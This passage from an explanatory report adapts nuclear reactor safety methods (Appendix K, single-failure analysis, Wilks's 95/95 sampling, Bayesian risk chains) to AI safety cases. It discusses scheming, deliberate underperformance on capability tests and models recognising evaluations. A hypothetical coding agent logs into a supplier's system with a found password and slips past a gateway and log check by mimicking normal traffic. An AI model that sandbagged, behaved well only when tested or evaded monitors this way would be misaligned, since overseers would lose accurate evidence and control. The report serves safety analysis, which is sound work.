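The US rule requires calculations for breaks of many sizes and in many places, up to a complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling system, with water pouring out of both ends. The company has to cover enough of them to be confident that it has found the most severe. Since 1988 it has been able to choose between two kinds of calculation. One is a realistic model with its uncertainty stated. The other follows the Code of Federal Regulations' *ECCS Evaluation Models*, usually known as Appendix K, which prescribes many of the pessimistic assumptions. (ECCS stands for emergency core cooling system.)

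For example, Appendix K requires the analyst to assume that the reactor has been running continuously at 102 percent or more of its licensed power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explained that the extra 2 percent allows for uncertainties such as errors in the plant's instruments (NRC 1999). The analyst must also assume 20 percent more heat from radioactive decay than the standard curve gives. Both assumptions raise the calculated fuel temperature. With a prescribed list like this, the regulator does not have to debate each input with each company, and the results are easier to compare.

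The rule also applies when a company finds an error in its model or changes the model. If the peak temperature moves by more than 50°F as a result, the company must tell the regulator within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. Smaller changes can wait for a yearly report unless they add up to more than 50°F. AI developers could similarly decide in advance how much a new model or tool may change a test result before somebody has to redo the safety analysis.

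### The cost of excessive pessimism

The prescribed assumptions turned out to be very pessimistic. Kessler and Fader (1977) reported a comparison that Combustion Engineering, a reactor manufacturer, had made for one of its designs. The company set the power in the hottest part of the core so that the Appendix K calculation gave a peak temperature of about 2,200°F. It then repeated the calculation at the same power with what it called best-judgement assumptions, and the peak temperature was 980°F lower, or roughly 1,220°F. At that temperature the cladding would neither rupture nor oxidise.

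The 980°F figure came from a company that would benefit from looser rules, and Kessler and Fader attached no statistical confidence level to it. The company also changed many assumptions at once. Removing the extra 20 percent of decay heat corrected the physics, but dropping the requirement for a complete break of the largest pipe and assuming that all the active safety equipment worked made the accident milder. We therefore cannot use the figure to determine how far Appendix K overstates the temperature in the accident that regulators wanted plants to survive.

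Later research nevertheless supported the general conclusion. In *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989), NRC staff described the Appendix K methods as highly conservative. They had found that limits derived from these methods restricted how some plants could operate, and that more realistic calculations could relax those limits without harming safety. They also thought that both the regulator and the industry were spending effort on assumptions known to be physically wrong instead of on real safety problems. Even the 2 percent allowance for instrument error limited power output, and in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K*, Travers (2000) asked the commissioners to approve relaxing it so that some plants could produce slightly more power.

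A cautious regulator might accept the expense of pessimistic assumptions, but the IAEA objects that they can also distort the analysis. An assumption that is pessimistic at the start of an accident may stop being pessimistic later, and a set of pessimistic assumptions can produce events in an order that would never happen. Pessimistic assumptions can also have effects that cancel out. If the coding company assumes that its agent works extremely fast, the damage per minute increases, but the burst of activity also sets off the alarm sooner, so the calculated damage may be smaller than for a slow agent that nobody notices. Pessimistic assumptions can also mask faults. If the analyst assumes that reviewers approve everything, nobody will discover that the review software shows only the first part of a long change, which would be easy to fix.

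The IAEA therefore wants analysts to choose the unfavourable values separately for each acceptance criterion. For particularly important scenarios, it also suggests a realistic calculation with stated uncertainty as a check.

Pessimism can quickly get out of hand when people combine it. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by British nuclear operators, gives the example of a calculation with three uncertain inputs. If the analyst makes each of them ten times worse than the best estimate, the result is a thousand times worse:

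10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000

The analyst may not realise this, since each choice looked reasonable when it was made. The guide lists four symptoms of a safety case that has gone too far:

- It is larger, more complex and more expensive than expected.
- It identifies many shortfalls, although a similar or more hazardous site with a valid safety case has few or none.
- It demands far more safety measures than such a site needs.
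- The people who own it or depend on it do not believe it.

The guide acknowledges that each of these can have other causes. Its examples are more persuasive than the list. At one site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, and the operator installed an interlock to keep the door shut whenever fuel was there. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock.

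In another case, a pessimistic assumption created a new hazard that could have hurt somebody. Designers gave a tank of radioactive liquid enough cooling for the hottest contents they could imagine. In use the tank became too cold, so operators shut off two of its four cooling coils. Safety reviewers later realised that a disused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding when somebody reopened the coil.

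The guide also gives an example of the opposite mistake. The writer of a safety case knew that there had been two fires at a facility in ten years, but argued that new precautions would prevent any more and assumed one fire in 10,000 years. That rate is 2,000 times lower than the record suggests. The Safety Case Forum recommends that writers label every pessimistic or optimistic assumption so that readers can judge their combined effect.

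### Inability arguments

AI developers have no counterpart to Appendix K, but they make pessimistic assumptions in inability arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) showed how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to raise the risk of cyberattacks unacceptably. It defined inability to mean that the model cannot do the harmful thing even with no safeguards in place. This test is more pessimistic than the single failure criterion, because the analyst assumes that every safeguard has failed at once.

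The template starts with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person with no technical training who uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer picks the "easiest" risk models, which demand the least skill from the AI. The easiest case serves as the bounding scenario, on the reasoning that an AI that cannot help an attacker even there is unlikely to be a serious danger elsewhere. This works if tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for an AI too, but an AI sometimes fails at tasks beginners find simple and succeeds at tasks experts find hard.

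Next, the developer turns each risk model into proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the real attack, and tests the AI model on them. A proxy task, like the cladding temperature, is a measurable substitute for what people care about. The developer has to show, with expert opinion or by testing people on the same tasks, that failing them indicates an inability to carry out the real attack.

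Two other sources of pessimism are strong elicitation and safety margins. In strong elicitation, testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. They may switch off its refusals, give it better tools, let it try many times and improve the instructions. A safety margin allows for whatever the testers still failed to find and for improvements after the test.

In an example with invented figures, experts expect serious harm from a model that can solve 60 percent of a set of exercises. The developer sets its limit at 40 percent. The highest score its testers can get from the model is 25 percent. The model passes by 15 points, and its safety margin, measured from the level at which the experts expect harm, is 35 points.

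The number 25 makes the comparison with reactors difficult. A reactor analyst can enter "102 percent power" into a reactor model, but a tester has to search for an AI model's maximum ability. If the tester didn't search hard enough, or the AI model deliberately underperformed, 25 is optimistic even though it looks pessimistic. A larger margin helps, but choosing its size requires some idea of how much the testers missed.

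Goemans and colleagues did not expect the tests to cover everything. They separated conventional attacks, which a developer can list and test for, from new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. For the new kinds, they proposed monitoring after release, a promise to revise the safety case if the monitoring finds something, and evidence that the developer could respond effectively.

The template dates from a time when developers could still rely largely on their models' limitations. A developer that suspects its model has critical cyber capability, as OpenAI did with Astra, can hardly argue that the model is unable to help an attacker. This kind of argument is still useful for abilities that models have not yet acquired.

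### Google DeepMind's scheming inability case

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case arguing that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. This argument avoids the much harder task of proving that the model has no such aims. Six outside reviewers later spent about four person-months in total examining the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised it as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model, but they also found many problems with it.

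The argument has two branches. In the first, DeepMind claims that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is working. In the second, DeepMind claims that tests show the model lacks at least one of them. If both abilities are necessary, the absence of either is enough:

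severe harm requires stealth and awareness; the model lacks stealth or lacks awareness; therefore it cannot cause severe harm.

The conclusion holds if the premises are true. Tests can support only the second branch. The first branch is a claim about every route to severe harm, so it serves the same purpose as a scenario set and fails if it omits a route.

The case also lacked a clear acceptance criterion. Barrett and colleagues point out that it never defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and left society to decide which incidents qualify. The reviewers thought DeepMind still had to state the scale of harm its case covered. For their review, they adopted their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

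The starting conditions were vague too. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. They also could not tell whether the "model" included the tools, memory and safeguards it would be used with.

The reviewers then looked for routes to harm that the case did not list. Some develop slowly. A model could weaken the company's safety systems, or staff could come to rely on it so heavily that they stop checking, and a later model could exploit the gap. Others are direct, such as an attack on critical infrastructure or the disruption of Google's services. The reviewers also noted that an unreliable model could cause severe harm without scheming. They were unsure whether DeepMind meant to include mistakes, or a human misusing a model that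 is also scheming.

Their best-known evidence against the first branch comes from two ordinary accidents. DeepMind had reasoned that normal oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change with access to something important got through without anyone needing to hide anything.

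CrowdStrike is the stronger of the two examples. Its failure clearly meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, while Knight Capital's loss was less than half that amount. Both failures were accidents and DeepMind's case is about scheming, but CrowdStrike's still undermines the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If an honest mistake can pass the checks, a deliberate one that looks the same might pass too. A schemer would still have a harder job, because CrowdStrike's failure was one bad update among many harmless ones, and a schemer would have to produce such a failure on purpose. That probably takes some skill at concealment, but the examples give good reason to doubt that it takes as much as the best humans have.

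On the second branch, the reviewers found that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that matters, that it would lack the abilities in real use. The tests could not rule out deliberate underperformance. DeepMind had identified several defeaters itself, but it had not estimated how much risk they left or explained why that risk was acceptable.

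It was also unclear how long the case would stay valid. The argument depends partly on the model lacking situational awareness, which the developer is working to increase because it makes a model more useful. Reactor designers, by contrast, do not try to make the cladding hotter. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro described alert thresholds set low enough to cover models developed before the next round of tests, which is the right kind of margin. The reviewers still wanted the case to specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

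The review also has limits. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents, so some of what they found missing may exist inside the company. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends. They also judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it only as research. Their findings are a good reason not to base such a decision on this argument, but they are not evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

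### A ten-minute limit for the coding agents

The company with the 1,000 coding agents cannot use an inability argument for its outside-system scenario, because logging in with a password found in an old file takes no special skill. But it can analyse how quickly it would stop an agent that did so. All the figures below are invented.

The company first sets the criterion, using time as a surrogate for damage to the supplier. Its engineers think that after about 20 minutes an agent could have changed too many of the supplier's records for the supplier to restore them. They set the limit at half that time, so any unauthorised action on an outside system must end within 10 minutes of the first login.

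Then they make the conditions unfavourable. The login happens at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, every agent is running, and the password allows changes to every record. For the single failure, they assume the fast alarm on the gateway does not sound, which leaves a slower automatic check of the logs. The engineer on call has to wake up, understand the alert and decide to stop the agents. A person or an automated system then has to withdraw the agents' access.

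| Step | Staff decide | Automatic cut-off decides |
|---|---|---|
| Log check detects the login | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Decision to stop the agents | 15 minutes | 1 minute |
| Withdrawal of access | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Result against the 10-minute limit | Fail | Pass |

The existing arrangement exceeds the limit by 11 minutes. Training the staff to respond faster would not be enough, since they would have to decide within 4 minutes of being woken. Going by the IAEA's example for control rooms, the company should not even count on a decision within 15 minutes. If the decision took 30 minutes, the total would be 36. An automatic cut-off brings the total down to 7 minutes, which is 3 minutes inside the limit and 13 minutes before the engineers expect lasting damage.

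But the 7-minute total assumes that the fast alarm is the part that fails. The engineers made that assumption before they added the cut-off, and the worst single failure is now the cut-off. If it doesn't work, the decision goes back to the person on call. Even if the fast alarm sounds instantly, the decision takes 15 minutes and the withdrawal takes 2, so the total is 17 minutes and the system fails the test again. To pass under the single failure criterion, the system needs a second cut-off that does not share a server, a login or a software update with the first.

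The pass also depends on the log check recognising the login at all. The supplier's address is on the approved list and the password is genuine, so an agent that changes one record at a time may look like normal traffic. In that case detection takes hours, and the speed of the cut-off hardly matters. The company should test the check with slow, inconspicuous logins as well as obvious ones. If the check misses the slow ones, the pass applies only to obvious logins.

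Withdrawing access also has to end the action. Some systems keep a connection open after the password stops working, and the company does not control the supplier's system. The company could close the connection at its own gateway, but changes the supplier's system has already accepted may continue to run. The cut-off also has to stop all 1,000 agents. If it stops only the one that triggered the alarm, another can read the note in the shared repository and log in with a different password, which begins a new period of access.

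The limit is based on a 20-minute estimate that came from watching the current version of the agent. If the next version works twice as fast, it will do the same damage in 10 minutes, and a 10-minute limit will leave no margin. The company could copy the American rule on model changes and require a new analysis whenever a release changes the agent's speed by more than a stated amount.

If the cut-off is so sensitive that false alarms stop 1,000 agents several times a day, engineers will start switching it off to get their work done. The company therefore has to decide who may do that and for how long, because the total goes back to 21 minutes while the cut-off is disabled.

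## Calculating a best estimate with stated uncertainty

In the ten-minute test, the coding company gave each step one unfavourable duration and added up the durations. An analyst who uses best estimate plus uncertainty instead gives most inputs a range of realistic values, repeats the calculation many times with different combinations of those values, and compares a result near the top of the spread with the same limit.

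### Why US regulators allowed it

US regulators issued the original loss-of-coolant rule and Appendix K in January 1974, when they knew much less about how emergency cooling behaves. By the late 1980s, research by the NRC, the industry and several foreign institutions had measured how pessimistic Appendix K was, and analysts could put reasonable error bounds on a realistic calculation.

*Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins Part 1* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes an early study in which analysts removed five of the prescribed assumptions one by one. This lowered the calculated peak temperature in the later part of the accident, when water is refilling the core, by about 700°F. All five assumptions concerned the physics, such as the heat from radioactive decay, so this comparison better isolates their effect than Combustion Engineering's, which also assumed a milder accident.

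In 1983 the NRC began to accept realistic models for parts of the calculation, and in 1988 it changed the rule to allow fully realistic ones. A company that uses a fully realistic model must show a "high probability", with the uncertainty included, that the plant will stay within the limits. The 1988 change brought the rule into line with the NRC's existing practice, because it already used realistic calculations for almost every other reactor safety question.

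### The method step by step

The NRC and its contractors developed a 14-step procedure to show that companies could meet this condition. Boyack and colleagues demonstrated it on a complete break of a large pipe in a Westinghouse reactor. Later methods use different statistics but follow much the same order.

The analysts first specify the accident, the plant and the output that matters. In the demonstration, that output was the peak cladding temperature. They could leave out the limits on oxidation and hydrogen as long as the cladding stayed too cool for the reactions that cause oxidation and produce hydrogen.

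Next, they rank the physical processes by how much they affect this output, because quantifying the uncertainty in every process would take too much work. Experts in the demonstration chose a handful, including the flow out of the break and the heat stored in the fuel. According to *Error Sources Considered in the "UMAE Driven" CIAU* (2011), a typical plant model has up to about 100,000 input parameters, and analysts vary only a few dozen of them. If the experts overlook an important process, the calculated range will be too narrow.

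The analysts then validate the computer model against experiments. The NRC wants a best-estimate model to predict the average of the experimental data, without deliberately erring on the safe side. Most experimental rigs are much smaller than a reactor, so tests in them may not show how accurate the model is for a full-size one. Boyack and colleagues report that their model predicted too much emergency water reaching the bottom of the vessel in small rigs and too little in a full-size one. The analysts also "freeze" the model, because any later change could make the validation results out of date.

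Analysts then give each uncertain input a range and a distribution. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) lists 46 such inputs for a smaller pipe break. For example, it treats every break size between 3 and 8 inches as equally likely and lets the delay before emergency injection vary between 15 and 27 seconds. The IAEA wants these ranges to come from experiments, measurements or plant records, and recommends a conservative value where that isn't feasible. It also asks analysts to separate natural randomness, such as when a pump happens to fail, from ignorance about how something works, which, unlike randomness, further research can reduce.

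Finally, the analysts run the model many times and compare an upper bound on the results with the limit. Boyack and colleagues calculated 184 points with the full model, fitted a simpler formula to them, and sampled that formula 50,000 times. In 95% of the samples, the temperature was 1,447°F or lower, at least 753°F below the limit. They then added corrections for effects the sampling left out.

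### The 95/95 standard and Wilks's formula

The NRC accepted 95% as a "high probability" mainly because engineers already used that level in similar work. Its 1989 guide did not require a separate confidence level. But an analyst with only a few dozen runs cannot know exactly where the 95% point lies, and the usual standard is now the stricter 95/95, which requires 95% confidence that at least 95% of outcomes lie below the bound.

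"At least 95% of outcomes" means that the modelled accident would turn out no worse than the bound at least 95% of the time. The "95% confidence" refers to the reliability of the sampling. If many teams repeated the analysis with fresh random inputs, about 95 or more in every 100 would get a bound high enough to cover that share of outcomes.

A formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the number of runs needed. Call the true 95% point T, so that 95% of all possible results lie below it. A single random run then has a 0.95 chance of landing below T. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them land below T is

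0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95^n

In that unlucky case, even the largest result is too low to serve as a bound. In every other case at least one run reaches T, so the largest result is high enough. The analyst therefore needs

1 − 0.95^n ≥ 0.95

With 58 runs the left side is 0.949, just below the required 0.95. With 59 it is 0.952, so the analyst needs 59 runs and takes the largest result as the bound.

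The derivation did not use the shape of the distribution or the number of inputs. An analyst who varies 46 inputs needs the same 59 runs as one who varies five, whereas fitting a simpler formula takes more runs as the number of inputs grows. This is a large part of the method's appeal when each run is slow. If two outputs, such as temperature and oxidation, must both stay within their limits, the analyst needs 93 runs.

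### Why 59 runs tend to overshoot

The largest of 59 results is usually well above the true 95% point. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (2017), Hallee and Metzroth, working at Idaho National Laboratory, measured the gap for a standard bell curve, where the true 95% point is 1.645. The largest of 59 results averaged 2.313, which is about 41% above the true value and close to the 99% point.

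In *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, Shockling of Westinghouse found the same tendency in reactor calculations. Shockling took about 2,700 temperatures from earlier loss-of-coolant analyses and treated them as the whole population, so that the true 95% point was known to be 1,771°F. Shockling then used a computer to draw 59 results at random, took the largest as the bound, and repeated this 10,000 times. The bound averaged 1,921°F, 150°F too high, but it was below the true value in 5% of the repetitions, as the theory predicts.

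More runs reduce the overshoot. With 181 runs, the fifth-largest result is also a 95/95 bound, and in Shockling's experiment it averaged only about 70°F too high and varied less between repetitions. This helps both regulators, who worry about the occasional bound that is too low, and plant operators, who worry about bounds that are needlessly high. Hallee and Metzroth recommended a compromise for their laboratory's own safety analyses, using 153 runs with the fourth-largest result as the bound.

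### The same arithmetic for AI tests

The coding company can apply Wilks's formula to its ten-minute limit. (All its figures are again invented.) It has now installed a second automatic cut-off, so the worst single failure is once more that the fast alarm does not sound. The company keeps that conservative assumption by switching the alarm off, then stages 59 unauthorised logins on a copy of the supplier's system, at times chosen at random from the agents' working hours.

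The slowest drill takes 8 minutes. The company can now claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of such logins would end within 8 minutes. That is within the limit but a minute longer than the conservative analysis gave. The company had assumed 4 minutes for the log check, but in the drills it sometimes took 5 when the agents were busy. One login in 20 could still take longer than 8 minutes, and the company can't tell from the drills how much longer.

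Many AI tests have no duration or temperature to rank, because the agent either misbehaves or it doesn't. The same reasoning still works. If an agent fails in 5% of trials, the chance of 59 clean trials in a row is 0.95^59, or a little under 5%. After 59 clean trials, a developer can therefore exclude a failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence. To exclude a failure rate above p, the developer needs enough clean trials that

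(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

When p is small, n is roughly 3 divided by p. The last column of the table applies each rate to the company's 5 million tasks a year.

| Failure rate excluded | Clean trials needed | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 20 | 59 | 250,000 |
| Above 1 in 100 | 299 | 50,000 |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5,000 |
| Above 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 500 |
| Above 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5 |

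A 95% standard that suits a rare pipe break is very weak for an agent that does thousands of tasks a day. The reactor analyst allows a 5% chance of exceeding the limit only after assuming that an unlikely accident has happened, while the developer allows it on every task.

The numbers in the table also hold only if no trial fails. If one does, the developer needs about 47,000 trials with only that one failure to exclude a rate above 1 in 10,000. The developer can't fix the fault and keep the old count, because the repaired agent is a different system from the one that passed the earlier trials.

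The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent, that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the real ones, and that the system does not change. All three assumptions are harder to satisfy with AI than with a reactor simulation.

### Independent trials

In a reactor analysis, the computer picks the inputs for each run at random, so one run doesn't affect the next. The IAEA still asks analysts to identify inputs that vary together, because treating them as unrelated can distort the result.

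AI testers often write a limited number of tasks and repeat each one. Suppose the coding company writes 300 tasks and runs each 100 times, for a total of 30,000 clean trials. If the agent handles a given task nearly the same way every time, the repeats add little information. The company then has evidence closer to that from 300 clean trials, which is enough to rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 100.

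A statistician would normally check for this by seeing whether failures cluster in particular tasks. That isn't possible when there are no failures, but the company can count near misses instead, such as times when the agent opened the file with the old password but didn't use the password.

Failures in real use can also depend on each other. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the company's agents would fail about twice a day on average. But if one agent saves a note in the shared repository about its method that others then use, hundreds of failures could happen in a single day after months without any. Isolated trials cannot show this, because each agent starts with an empty repository.

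### Tests that a model recognises

Reactor experiments also differ from real accidents. For example, most use electrically heated rods in place of nuclear fuel, and the NRC requires analysts to account for the difference. But an AI model, unlike a fuel rod, may pick up cues that it is in a test and act on them.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) reports that frontier models can often tell when they are being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The benchmark compares transcripts of AI companies' published evaluations with transcripts of real use. It measures how reliably a model tells the two apart and how easy each evaluation is to recognise. A developer could use the second measurement to find and replace its most obvious tests.

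*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned. The model raised the possibility of being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. The paper also cites 2025 work by Needham and colleagues, who observed evaluation awareness in models whose weights anyone can download, and by Chaudhary and colleagues, who found that it appears to increase with model size.

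A developer cannot solve the problem by discarding the tests in which the model mentions being tested, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. All the models examined in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* distinguished evaluation from real use somewhere in their internal processing.

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly the same way in real use, so these findings don't show that clean test results are wrong. They do remove the usual reason for assuming that the results also hold outside testing.

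Test results can be much weaker evidence of an agent's failure rate if it behaves differently in tests than in real tasks. Suppose that the coding agent makes an unauthorised login once in 1,000 real tasks. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 of them without a failure. If it instead recognised four in five of those tests and always behaved well in them, only the other 599 could reveal a failure, and its chance of a clean record would rise to 55%. If it recognised every test, it would pass them all, however many were run.

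The company could avoid artificial tests by counting failures in real work, where the agents complete 30,000 tasks in a day and a half. These tasks come from the right distribution by definition. But the company would have to notice every failure, including those that are hard to detect, and each failure could harm a real supplier. This approach suits minor mistakes that engineers can reverse, but it is a poor way to find out whether an agent will attack somebody.

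### An unchanged system

Boyack and colleagues could freeze their computer model for the whole analysis. An AI developer can also freeze a model's weights, but new instructions, tools or reading material can still change the agent's behaviour and put the earlier trials in doubt.

Repeating 30,000 trials after every small change may cost too much. The IAEA has a less demanding rule for new versions of reactor software, which is to run an established set of test cases and explain any significant difference from the previous version. The coding company could do the same with a few hundred tasks. If the results differ, it should start counting trials again from zero. Otherwise, it has some reason to keep relying on the old trials, though a few hundred tasks could easily miss a change in the rate of a failure that happens once in 10,000.

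An agent's surroundings can change even when the agent stays the same. An attacker who finds an instruction that misleads the agent will use it repeatedly. A trick that was too rare to show up in the tests could then appear in thousands of real tasks within a week.

### Inputs, model form and missing scenarios

Random sampling accounts for uncertainty about an input, such as the size of the break or the temperature of the water, only if the analyst chose to vary that input and gave it the right range.

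Uncertainty about the model's form needs separate treatment, because the equations may be wrong or incomplete and running them more often will not reveal it. In the 1988 demonstration, the computer model had no equations for nitrogen dissolved in the water and contained a faulty version of a heat-transfer formula. Boyack and colleagues estimated separate corrections for these and three other effects and added them to the sampled result. The total rose from 1,447°F to 1,572°F, and the peak moved to a later stage of the accident. Yu and colleagues' model was too coarse to capture small hot spots, so they required the calculated temperature to stay below 600°C instead of the usual 1,200°C.

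Shockling states that a 95/95 bound applies to the computer model's predictions for the accident as the analyst defined it. The bound would apply directly to the plant only if the model were perfect. Suppose a model gave temperatures 150°F too low. On Shockling's figures, the 59-run bound would then average about the true 95% point, because its usual overshoot would cancel the error, but the 181-run bound, which overshoots less, would average about 80°F below that point. With a faulty model, extra runs can therefore make the bound less safe while making it look more precise.

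Sampling does not reveal missing scenarios either. Yu and colleagues ran their model 59 times for each of three combinations of working safety equipment, and all 177 runs began with a break in the same pipe. Even for a chosen accident, the quantified uncertainty may not be the most important one. The NRC noted that in small pipe breaks, errors in the calculation matter much less than whether the equipment works and whether the operators recognise what is happening.

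The coding company's 59 drills have the same limits. They sample the time of day and how busy the agents are, but the 8-minute bound would still be wrong if the model's form were in error, as it would be if the supplier's real system kept connections open longer than the copy does. The bound also doesn't apply to an agent that changes one record at a time to avoid notice, because no drill staged that scenario. To cover it, the company would have to add it to the scenario set and run a new series of drills.

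## Estimating the likelihood and size of AI harms

The coding company's 59 drills all began with an unauthorised login. They show how quickly the company would stop one, but not how often one would happen or what it would cost the supplier. The company needs a risk model to estimate the frequency and cost.

AI developers mostly publish test scores rather than estimates of how likely and how large harms would be. Touzet and colleagues point out that a capability score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace one.

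### Building the chain

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a six-step procedure that SaferAI developed mainly for cyberattacks. The analyst chooses the scenarios, breaks each one into quantities that somebody can estimate, and estimates them for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The analyst then picks the AI test results that bear on each quantity, asks experts how an AI with those results would change it, and combines the answers. For a deliberate attack, the combination looks like this:

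expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability of success is a chain of its own. For an attack with three steps, it is

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)

The vertical bar means "given". Each probability has to apply to attackers who have completed the earlier steps, and those attackers are probably more skilled than average.

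Splitting the chain of steps more finely makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a list of very specific steps leaves out other ways of reaching the same point. Experts may also imagine a different attack at each step, so that their combined estimates don't correspond to any attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues generally stop splitting once an expert can estimate the step.

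A risk model also depends on which scenarios it includes. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method, far too many to model, so they favoured those that were plausible and had been common in the past. They accept that this biases the selection towards familiar attacks, but argue that it is justified because they were looking only 12 months ahead.

### The coding agents' outside logins

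Suppose that 1 million of the agents' 5 million tasks a year involve connecting to an outside system. (These figures and all the others for the company are invented.) We call each of these tasks a run. In 1 run in 10,000, the agent attempts an unauthorised action on the outside system. The gateway misses 5 percent of these attempts, and the log check, which triggers the automatic cut-off, misses 10 percent.

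1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5

The company should therefore expect one successful attempt every two years. If successes are independent, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39 percent.

The multiplication assumes that the log check is as good at catching the attempts that got past the gateway as it is at catching the rest. That is doubtful. An agent that uses a genuine password at an approved address is hard for either safeguard to detect. If the log check misses half of what the gateway misses, the result is five times higher:

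1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5

The chance of at least one success in a year is now about 92 percent. A company that tested the two safeguards separately would still measure 5 and 10 percent. To find the difference, it has to test them together, or at least test the log check on attempts that the gateway let through.

The attempt rate is even less certain. The table shows what happens if it is ten times lower or higher.

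| Runs with an attempt | Attempts a year | Successes a year, safeguards independent | Successes a year, log check misses half of what the gateway misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 25 |

The figures range from one success in 20 years to about one every two weeks. The averages also don't show the clustering that a shared note could cause. An average of 0.5 a year could mean one isolated login every two years or 50 logins on a single day once a century, and these call for quite different preparations.

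### Bayesian networks

Touzet and colleagues argue that published estimates tend to overlook dependence between events. One way to account for it is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each event has a probability for every combination of its direct causes occurring or not occurring.

For the coding company, the common cause could be whether an attempt looks like normal traffic. Suppose that 20 of the 100 attempts a year do. The gateway misses a quarter of those 20 and the log check misses half of them, while both safeguards catch all of the other 80. Overall, the gateway still misses 5 attempts in 100 and the log check still misses 10. Both miss

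20 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 2.5

This is the higher figure again, but now the company can see where it comes from. The company could lower it by finding a sign of trouble that doesn't depend on the traffic, such as an agent logging in to a system unrelated to its assigned task. The company can also use the network to reason from a result back to its cause. If an attempt has got past the gateway, it must have looked normal, so the chance that the log check will miss it rises from 10 to 50 percent.

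Modelling these dependencies requires more estimates. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Modellers therefore leave some arrows out, and every missing arrow is an assumption of independence. Murray and colleagues, for example, did not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier attack would probably attract more people. For simplicity, they also assigned zero probability to routes missing from their diagrams, which makes their estimates too low if such routes exist.

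If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate of harm based on its test results will be too low. This common cause of error could outweigh everything else. Adding more scenarios does not help, because they all rely on the same test results.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes Bayesian networks, as part of a method for setting numerical risk limits for AI-assisted cyberattacks. It argues that the limits should be numerical so that developers can tell when they are approaching one, but acknowledges that the networks have important limitations.

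### Intervals and Monte Carlo simulation

So far the company has changed one input at a time. A Monte Carlo simulation varies all the uncertain inputs together by random sampling, as in a reactor analysis. For AI harms, though, the input ranges often come from opinion instead of measurement.

Suppose the company keeps the independent safeguards and draws only the attempt rate at random, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, with the lower tenfold range as likely as the upper. Half the results fall below 0.5 successes a year, and nine in ten lie between about 0.06 and 4. But the average is about 1.1, roughly twice the best-guess figure, because the high values are much further from 0.5 than the low ones. An analyst who multiplies one best guess by another can therefore underestimate the expected harm even if every guess is reasonable.

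The size of the harm makes this worse. Suppose that 99 successes in 100 cost the supplier $20,000 to put right, and that one in 100 corrupts records that the supplier's own customers rely on, at a cost of $10 million. The average cost is then

0.99 × $20,000 + 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $119,800

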